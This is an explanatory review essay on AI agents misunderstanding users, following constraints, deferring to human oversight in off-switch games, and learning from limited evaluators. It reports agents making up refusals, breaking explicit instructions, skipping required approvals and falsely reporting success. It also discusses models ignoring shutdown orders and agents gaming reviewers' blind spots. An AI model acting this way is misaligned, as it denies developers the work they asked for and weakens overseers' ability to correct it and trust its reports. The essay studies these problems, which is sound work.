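In 44% of the cases where agents misread a developer's intention, the cause was a request that left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. Agents also sometimes treated a question about the code as permission to change it.

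Lost context accounted for only 4% of all episodes, but this may be an underestimate. Tang and colleagues attributed 36% to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, a label they used only when no more specific cause fitted. The model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time, so some of these episodes may have been cases where the agent lost track of a rule.

The study can detect only misreadings that developers noticed and complained about in the chat. It misses those they fixed without comment or never found. It probably undercounts inaccurate reports, because a convincing one can stop the developer from looking for the problem. Tang and colleagues also left out preferences, interests and values, because chat logs are poor evidence of them. In the example of the parent's assistant, their method would detect a complaint about a deleted concert, but probably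 not a lie to a client that the parent never discovered.

About 90% of the episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust without damaging the software, and only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. This is reassuring about these sessions but less so about agents working alone, because where the log showed how a problem ended, the developer had to object in 91% of cases and the agent corrected itself in 3%.

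### Noticing that something is missing

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied what people leave out of their questions. For two weeks, they followed three junior researchers who were using a research agent, which searches for sources and writes a report. They collected 203 questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the final wording added information. This was most often the scope, such as a period or a country (45%), followed by a technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

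They then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets and gave both versions to three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. Without the details, the reports covered less of what the full question asked for, but their citations were about as accurate as before. A reader could therefore check every source without noticing that the report answered a different question. The agents also used more search words that appeared in neither the question nor anything they had retrieved, which suggests they were filling the gaps from their training.

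Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the larger gaps, which are also harder to fill by guessing, so this result does not show that stating assumptions is harmful. A stated assumption also gives the reader a chance to object, which the scores don't count.

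Language models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still not ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, all now old, on 1,000 questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When given only the question itself, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time.

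These figures probably overstate the gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent success at recognising ambiguity came from a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when someone raised the possibility. Still, they hardly ever raised it themselves, and they did so even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

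Agents that can act may invent details missing from an instruction. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which agents tended to make up values that a tool required, much as an assistant might enter "one hour" because the calendar requires a duration. It also cites a test in which ten models asked too few questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations got longer.

Telling a model to ask when in doubt does not seem to be enough. In experiments reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models with such instructions either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training worked better. The researchers rewarded a small model for asking only when the user's question was ambiguous, and for asking clarifying questions whose answers made a correct final answer more likely. It beat the strongest competing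 method, which used a larger model, across three sets of test questions. Such training needs examples where somebody already knows what the user meant, which are easier to find for factual questions than for tasks like planning a parent's week.

### How models expect people to choose

An agent that guesses what an instruction means instead of asking relies on its expectations about people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested those expectations in five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

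In the first experiment, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would choose, such as a sure $5 or an even chance of $10. Liu and colleagues had records of people's actual choices for 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payoff, while people's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's choices. Models that answered without reasoning matched neither the rule nor the people well. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

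Average payoff is a narrow standard of rationality. Someone who takes a sure $5 over a 50% chance of $11 may dislike risk. The models therefore probably overlooked some of people's preferences as well as their mistakes.

In the second experiment, the models saw pairs of choices between bundles of sweets and judged which choice in each pair was stronger evidence that the person choosing liked a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 choices correlated at 0.97 with a ranking by people in an earlier psychology experiment.

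Both results can be true because people often depart from the rational rule in their own choices but tend to assume that other people's choices serve those people's goals. In the earlier psychology experiment, people's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model built on this assumption. The language models' answers seem to reflect the same assumption, so their predictions of people's choices are too rational, while their interpretations of those choices resemble people's own.

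An interpretation can therefore seem reasonable to everyone and still be wrong. If the parent works through the concert because they forgot the date, a friend and an AI assistant might both conclude that the work mattered more to them. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict other people's gambles, so their results don't show whether a human assistant would have predicted better than the models.

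Some more recent studies test related abilities, though they do not repeat these two experiments. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as predicting people's moves in economic games and their answers to personality surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average person better than models trained specially on behavioural data did, but they underestimated how much people differ. That is a serious weakness in an assistant, which serves one particular person. It may accurately predict when most people like to have lunch but be too confident that the parent likes to eat then too.

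In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models' own choices closely resembled the choices they predicted people would make. Other recent work also examines models' own choices. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies of strategic games and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people are. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise.

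*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between standard and premium products. Like people, the models chose the premium product more often when the purchase was presented as a treat instead of a routine replacement. This resemblance may be superficial. According to the economic theory being tested, people choose this way because a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality, but only 26% of the analysed combinations of model and context showed both changes. A model that resembles people only superficially could predict the parent's usual choice correctly and then go wrong when the price changed.

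The newer evidence suggests that models still underestimate how much people differ from one another. It does not show whether a current model would make the same errors about gambles as GPT-4o.

### Losing track of what still applies

People also change their minds halfway through a task. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned tasks that fit in one message into conversations of up to seven messages, in which the user added details, revised them and switched between tasks. By the end of each conversation, the user wanted exactly what the original message had asked for. GPT 5.5 solved 99% of the maths problems when given a single message and 80.5% in conversation. On software tasks, GPT 5.5's score fell only from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 86% to 84%. But GPT 5.1's score fell from 72% to zero, apparently because it used up the actions it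 was allowed.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated some of the possible causes in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. In one of their 414 tasks, a user buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then either confirms the change or drops it. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

| How the user gives the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
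| In one message | 91.7% |
| Over several messages | 55.4% |
| Over several messages, with two that only clarify | 51.0% |
| Over several messages, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| Over several messages, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

New errors after a proposed change often contained the rejected or replaced detail. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect. The table supports this, but the effect is modest. A rejected proposal lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points more than two harmless clarifications did, while spreading the task over several messages lowered it by 36. That larger drop may occur because models make assumptions before they have all the details, an explanation from earlier research cited in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026).

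Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues put the task, the proposal and the rejection into one message, accuracy still fell from 91.7% to 84.2%. That message contained all the information the model needed, so it must have had trouble working out which number applied. Newer models were also affected, though results varied by task. A rejected proposal during a conversation lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's maths score from 77% to 62%. Claude Sonnet 5's maths score did not change, but its coding score fell from 88% to 81%.

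An agent in a long conversation also has to keep track of what the person believes. This is part of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested it with generated conversations in which someone's beliefs change. In one, a customer thinks a restaurant takes same-day bookings until the manager explains that it needs 24 hours' notice. Six models, all small or fairly old, reliably identified what a person believed after such a change but were much worse at recalling the earlier belief.

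Earlier beliefs matter because they explain earlier choices. Suppose a parent in London books a 9 a.m. call, thinking the client is in London too, and then learns the client is in New York. An agent that remembers only the corrected belief might conclude that the parent is willing to call clients at 4 a.m. New York time.

These results seem to conflict, since Nguyen and colleagues' models favoured the latest information while Chen and colleagues' models acted on details that no longer applied. The tasks may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues asked directly what someone believed, whereas Chen and colleagues had the models use the information to do something else. Models may be able to state what a user currently wants and still fail to act on it, much as they recognise ambiguity when asked about it. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models, but it fits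 a warning from Mirsky and colleagues that results on theory-of-mind tests depend on how the task is worded, and that good scores do not establish social reasoning in sustained interaction.

Mirsky and colleagues propose keeping an explicit record of what the agent thinks the person believes and wants, including each entry's evidence, history and degree of certainty. Such a record could show that "keep Wednesdays free" came from the parent on the 2nd and expires at the end of the month. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* mentions one coding agent that already works from a model of its user's goals, constraints and preferences.

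Training can also help. Chen and colleagues gave four fairly small models full conversations and trained each to answer as an unmodified copy of itself would if it saw only a clean statement of the current task. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

### Understanding an instruction and not following it

A better record will not help if the agent knows the rule and still breaks it. Tang and colleagues attributed 74% of broken constraints to agents not following instructions they had clearly received. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval developers required, sometimes after repeated objections. In another 5%, agents followed their usual practice instead of an explicit instruction. For example, they refused to use an AI model the developer had named because their knowledge was out of date.

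One way to tell whether an agent has misunderstood an instruction or understood it and failed to follow it is to have the agent state the task and its constraints before it starts. If the statement is wrong, the agent has misunderstood and needs information, such as a fuller request, the answer to a question or a corrected record. If the statement is right but the agent still breaks the rule, explaining the rule again probably won't help much. It would be better to have software enforce the rule, for example with a calendar that blocks Wednesday bookings.

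This test can mislead, because an agent may repeat "keep Wednesdays free" correctly but not realise that the 14th is a Wednesday. That is still a failure of understanding, but the calendar would catch it too. When a rule is precise enough, it makes sense to have software enforce it without first establishing why the agent might break it.

The person also needs evidence that does not come from the agent. In 28% of the inaccurate reports that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had also broken a constraint, and it typically falsely reported meeting the developer's condition. A developer can require a test to pass before a task counts as finished, and the parent can look at the calendar instead of the assistant's summary.

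Developers may need such checks more as they delegate more. Broken constraints made up 49% of episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, and 32% in code editors. The overall rate of episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share. This does not mean that either became more common, but agents seem to have improved more slowly at following constraints and reporting accurately than at programming. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than obedience to constraints or honest reporting, because working code is easier to measure. If so, agent developers will need ways to measure the other two.

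Values are harder to enforce than rules about dates. Calendar software can block a Wednesday booking, but it can't check whether an AI assistant's message to a client is honest.

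## Who should decide when both can be wrong

When software cannot check whether a message is honest, somebody has to judge it, and most proposals give the person the final say. The argument for this depends on people knowing their own values better than the agent does, acting on them reliably, and having the facts they need. If all of this were true, an agent designed to serve someone would gain nothing by acting without permission, but people forget and skim, and agents often know things their overseers don't.

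### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the argument as a game between a person and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive a payoff equal to the action's value to the person if it happens, and zero if it doesn't. The person knows this value, but the robot can only estimate it.

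Suppose the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones. A robot that waits for their decision gets the benefit of the good actions and avoids the harm of the bad ones, so acting at once or switching off can never do better on average. Even a robot that is 99% sure of its action should wait, because asking does no harm and the person will prevent a mistake in the other 1% of cases.

The robot has this incentive only because the person's decision carries information about the action's value. If lightning sometimes hit the off switch at random, the robot would have a good reason to protect the switch.

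A robot that is certain what an action is worth has no incentive to wait for a person's decision. It learns nothing by waiting, and any chance that the person will decide wrongly makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

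### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Most overseers fall somewhere between the toddler and the person who never errs. Suppose an assistant could accept a speaking invitation on a parent's behalf. It estimates a 60% chance that accepting is worth +10 to the parent and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Ignoring the invitation is worth 0. If the parent gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the invitation is good or bad, the averages are:

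- accept without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- ask a parent who is always right: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- ask a parent who errs at rate e: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Asking is better than accepting only if e is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the invitation is bad. The two numbers match because, when the stakes are equal and the person errs equally often in both directions, review helps only if the person is wrong less often than the agent would be by going ahead. If 95% of an agent's proposals are good, its reviewer must be wrong less than 5% of the time for review to help.

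Real reviewers tend to err more in one direction. Suppose the parent approves every good invitation but catches only 13.6% of bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands. Asking the parent then yields 6 − 0.864 × 4, or about 2.5. That is roughly 0.5 better than not asking, so a small amount of lost time and interruption would cancel the gain. The gain would also disappear if the parent turned down a little over 9% of the good invitations.

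Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of asking for any probabilities and stakes. With two options, they point out, every kind of irrationality comes down to some chance of picking the worse one. Leaving out the cost of asking, their result implies that asking is better than acting when

P(bad) × P(person stops a bad action) × average harm > P(good) × P(person blocks a good action) × average benefit

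When the stakes are high, the agent may do better to do nothing than to ask. If a bad invitation is worth −100 to the parent instead of −10, accepting without asking averages −34. Asking the parent who catches 13.6% of bad invitations averages about −29, which is still much worse than ignoring the invitation. The parent would have to catch more than 85% for asking to be better than ignoring. A weak reviewer can therefore do harm if having one leads someone to let an agent attempt things it should not.

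Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the noisy-choice model for their own analysis of fallible people. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

incentive to wait = σ² × (how strongly approval depends on the action's value) − |μ| × P(person overrules the robot)

The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the person's approval depends more on whether the action is good. The robot therefore has little reason to ask a person who approves almost everything.

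In the noisy-choice model, people make fewer errors as the stakes rise. That seems too optimistic for someone clicking through permission prompts, who may not notice that the stakes have changed.

### An agent that learns when to disobey

The person's main advantage in the off-switch game is knowing what they value, and an agent can reduce that advantage by learning what the person values. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the person's values from them, and decides each time whether to obey.

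"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that learns what the person wants from their orders, using a correct model of the person, can do better than one that follows every order. An obedient robot can only do as well as the person giving the orders. The learning robot can use earlier orders to recognise a mistaken one, and eventually it obeys only when the order is right. When the person is less reliable, the learning robot has a larger advantage in the end but learns more slowly, because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

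These results require the robot to have the right model. In simulations where the person cared about ten features of each action, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

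An assistant with no concept of a school run might wrongly treat a parent's refusals of mid-afternoon calls as mistakes and start accepting the calls.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect the problem. The robot obeys every order for a while. For each order, it infers the human's values from that order alone and checks whether those values would have led it to choose the same action. With the inference method they recommend, a robot that has the necessary features should almost always agree with the order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

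### When the agent's confidence is mistaken

An agent decides whether to ask by using its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the invitation is good and knows that the parent gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. It calculates that accepting is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so it accepts. If the true chance that the invitation is good is 60%, accepting is worth 2 and asking is worth 5. The assistant's arithmetic was right, but its wrong estimate leaves the parent worse off by 3 on average.

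Lowering an agent's confidence makes it easier to correct, but too little confidence makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with exaggerated uncertainty is more willing to wait but produces less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent whose reward function can be wrong. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the agent treat a harmful outcome as a benefit, and that outcome is possible half the time. In the resulting 5% of cases, the agent ignores an order to shut down, because no evidence about the person's preferences can correct the sign, and the person loses 50. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The most anyone can earn in the game is 2, so no set of orders gives the person a positive average payoff.

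Carey then considers an agent hard-coded to obey a shutdown order, whatever it has inferred. The person can now order a safe action worth 1 and shut the agent down if it does something else. The average payoff is 0.9.

Even this protection fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the shutdown order works. But rewarding the agent for shutting down may lead it to do so when it is functioning properly and nobody wants it to. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also makes deference a separate priority, so that deference does not depend on the agent's uncertainty about its task.

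Carey's example is a strong reason to keep a stop button that does not depend on the agent's judgement, but a much weaker reason to have a person approve every action. A stop button is useful even if its owner rarely presses it, provided they notice serious trouble in time. If a person has to approve every action, their everyday mistakes affect every decision.

### When each side knows something the other does not

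The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

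| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running it is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1.

Under the best policy, the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four outcomes are now +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 1.75. The agent does better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational person, because it knows that legacy code can do little harm and the person does not know which type of code the agent has.

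Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely decide alone, even if there are facts neither knows. The same is true of a side that the other can tell everything it has observed. In the file example, if the agent could tell the person "this is modern code", the person would decide correctly every time, for an average of 2.

Giving the person more information never lowers the payoff the pair can achieve, but it can mean that the agent asks less often under the best policy. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how good an arrangement is.

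A request can also be a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. She values the retrieval at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so its expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

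Since 49 is positive, she would approve the retrieval if the robot asked. The robot predicts this, so it avoids the penalty of 100 for asking and goes ahead, and the stack probably falls.

The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. Its request then raises the operator's estimate of a hazard from 30% to certainty, and she stops the retrieval. The robot is unsure of her priorities and sees only a 50% chance that she would want it stopped. Even so, asking only after finding a hazard gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking.

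A robot that asked before every retrieval would lose this benefit, because its requests would leave her estimate at 30%. An overseer who receives hundreds of routine requests has the same problem even when fully alert, because being asked does not help identify the dangerous request.

### Whether teams decide better in practice

These games show when review could help, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

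Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

When people were better than the AI, human-AI teams did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Teams also did worse than their stronger member when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). They did better on creative tasks such as writing, though this gain (g = 0.19) could have been due to chance.

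The average does not describe every team. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The baseline is also demanding, because an organisation has to know which member is better before it can give that member the job.

Two years later, the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find studies and extract the results, and made small checks themselves. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

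Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also measured the AI alone, so the second result covers a small and perhaps unusual part of the research. The analysis also excludes studies that have not been peer-reviewed, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind current ones.

The newer results are less encouraging about teams in which the person is stronger than the AI. In the 2024 analysis, these teams did clearly better than the person alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained a lot from working with a stronger AI but did not gain as much when they were the stronger member. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this was an exploratory comparison between studies, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result.

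Results from medicine are similar, if milder. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams did better than both members less often than the researchers expected. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled studies of how well readers find broken bones on scans:

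| Reader | Fractures found | Healthy patients correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 89% | 92% |
| People alone | 83% | 93% |
| People with AI | 88% | 93% |

People with AI did about as well here as the AI alone. Only three studies tested people with AI, and the rows come from different studies, so the small differences between rows mean little.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) is the clearest recent exception to the general pattern. It analysed the answers of 667 people who worked on questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama alone got 39%. People working with either model did better than people alone, and those working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that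 working with GPT-4o improved people's performance by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama improved it by 16.

People even improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Practice on similar questions could have helped them, but a further analysis that allowed for learning and fatigue gave much the same results.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to older data from 1,621 people. Some saw an AI recommendation with an explanation but could not discuss it. Almost all of their gain came from following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than those who didn't.

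The difference may come from the conversation, but the two datasets also differ in their people, tasks and AI systems. If conversation is the reason, that is a problem for overseers, because their job is to catch the AI's mistakes and a permission prompt is much more like a one-way recommendation than a conversation.

### What it takes to beat the better member

Researchers use the term *complementarity* for a team that decides better than its better member would alone. It requires the members to make different errors and someone to know which one to trust when they disagree.

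Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they always get the same questions wrong, combining their answers cannot raise accuracy above 80%. If their errors are unrelated, at least one of them is right 96% of the time. But they will disagree on 32% of questions, and if they settle those disagreements by tossing a coin, the team will still be right only 80% of the time.

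As the AI becomes more accurate, a person can add less by overruling it and has more difficulty telling when to do so. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 70%, at least one of them is right on 98.5% of questions. A team that always chose the right answer when either of them had it would therefore beat the AI alone by 3.5 percentage points. The two disagree on 32% of questions, and the AI is right in 89% of those disagreements, so overruling it every time would lower the team's accuracy to 70%. The person improves on the AI only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it.

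Two tasks from one experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis fit this account. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI alone. If people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, a team that chose the correct answer whenever either member had it would have scored about 95% on birds and 88% on reviews.

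Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. This is plausible, because someone who knows birds can often tell that the AI has confused two species, while someone who cannot spot a fake review has little basis for judging whether the AI is right to call it fake. But these are only two tasks, and they differ in other ways besides how good people are at them.

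In the data on one-way recommendations, participants got only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have had by always choosing correctly between their own judgement and the AI's. They also differed widely in how readily they deferred. Someone who defers a lot will look like a good decision-maker with an accurate AI and a poor one with an inaccurate AI, even though their skill hasn't changed.

Knowing when to trust an AI seems to be partly a separate skill from doing the task alone. In the conversation experiment, the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. People whose messages showed more attention to what the AI knew or had understood did better with it, but not when working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the discouraging average in the 2024 meta-analysis reflects too little attention to human learning.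 That seems reasonable, since people can hardly learn when an AI is reliable if they never find out which of its answers were right.

Even skilled reviewers add little if a machine already catches the same errors. Anthropic's testers, for example, caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. A company choosing a reviewer should therefore consider which errors only that person finds, as well as how many they find in total.

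### Accuracy and legitimacy

All these experiments score decisions against known answers. Even the moral reasoning questions in Riedl and Weidmann's data had a correct option. Many of a parent's decisions have no correct answer to check against, and in some of them the parent would have reason to complain even if the assistant chose well.

Suppose the assistant predicts, with 95% confidence, that the parent will choose the school concert over taking a grandparent to hospital. It accepts the concert and tells the grandparent to find a taxi. Even if the prediction is right, the parent can object that the decision was not the assistant's to make. The parent has to face the grandparent afterwards and explain a choice that the assistant made for them based on what it expected them to choose. If the parent had not made up their mind, they may also have had no settled preference for the assistant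 to predict.

Medicine already treats the right to decide as separate from the ability to judge correctly. A surgeon usually knows far more than a patient about whether an operation will work, but still needs the patient's consent, and the patient can refuse regardless of how much medicine they know.

The earlier calculation could account for this by giving some value to deciding for oneself. With an error rate of 45%, asking the parent about the speaking invitation yields 1.5, against 2 for accepting without asking. If having the choice is worth more than 0.5 to the parent, the assistant should ask. This is fine for speaking invitations but seems wrong for surgery, where the duty to ask does not depend on how much the patient enjoys making decisions. In such cases, consent is better treated as a limit on what the agent may do than as a benefit to weigh.

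A right to decide has limits. The parent can decide how to spend an evening, but approving a lie to a client does not make it acceptable, because the client has a claim too. The parent can also delegate. Someone who tells an assistant to move internal meetings without asking first has exercised their authority, provided they understood what they were handing over and can take it back.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that medical studies should compare doctors using AI with doctors working alone, partly because regulations require human oversight. That is the right comparison for a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge and is deciding whether to buy the software. A legislature deciding whether to keep the oversight requirement also needs to know how the AI performs alone, because if it does better without a doctor, the requirement makes patients' care worse.

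Someone who approves a decision after a three-second glance will catch few errors, and is hardly exercising authority if they don't know what they are approving. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites one set of interviews in which clinicians regarded it as non-negotiable that they could both understand a system's conclusion and override it. If they could override a conclusion but not understand it, their control would be little more than formal.

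How an organisation should respond to a poor reviewer therefore depends on why that person has the final say. If the only reason is to catch errors, and the reviewer catches almost none, the organisation should find a better check. But if the decision belongs to the reviewer, as the choice between the concert and the hospital belongs to the parent, the poor record is a reason to give them clearer information and more time.

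## What agents learn from limited evaluators

When a parent approves a bad plan for the week after a three-second glance, the effects may outlast that week, because developers can use approvals, ratings and corrections to train later versions of the agent. One tired person's mistake can then become part of what the agent aims for. An evaluator is anyone whose judgement enters training in this way, whether a paid rater comparing answers or a user tapping "yes".

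### From ratings to a learned aim

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes its three stages. First, developers train a language model to imitate good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version.

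Human limits can affect every stage of training. The people who write the examples can make mistakes. Raters can miss an error, run out of time, or never see what the agent did. The reward model usually relies on the noisy-choice model, which treats wrong choices as random slips, so it will treat a consistent bias towards confident answers as something people value. The last stage favours whatever scores highest, and an answer that exploits a rater's blind spot can score as well as a good one.

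Random rater errors do much less harm than systematic ones. If raters pick the better of two answers 60% of the time and otherwise err at random, the better answer will almost certainly win a majority of 1,000 ratings. But if they pick the more confident answer 60% of the time whether or not it is right, 1,000 ratings will only reinforce the reward model's bias toward confident answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could cause systematic errors, because raters who work under the same stressful conditions may all shift in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but have not yet done so.

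Some developers also train agents on ordinary use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison test with real users, retraining made the agent's edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These signals come from people doing real work, which is an advantage over simulations, but an edit with a silent defect also stays in the code until somebody finds it.

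### How much an approval is worth as evidence

Suppose 90% of the actions an agent proposes are acceptable. A reviewer approves all of those and also approves 86.4% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. The probability that an approved action was acceptable is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.864) = 0.912

The approval has raised a 90% belief to about 91%. An approval would raise the belief to 95% if the reviewer caught half of the bad actions, and to 99% if they caught nine in ten.

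A rejection is much better evidence than an approval, because this reviewer rejects only bad actions. But they reject only about 14 of every 1,000 actions, and approve 86 bad ones along with the 900 good ones. If a developer used the approved actions as training examples of good behaviour, almost 9% of the examples would be bad, compared with 10% without any review.

More approvals help only if they are independent. It would take 17 such reviewers, each judging the same action separately, to raise the belief from 90% to 99%. Repeated approvals from one person who isn't reading provide no evidence.

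Training on this reviewer's approvals would also give the agent a poor incentive, because it could raise its chance of approval by the same 13.6 percentage points either by replacing a bad action with a good one or by describing the bad action so that nobody ever rejects it.

### Evaluators who run out of time

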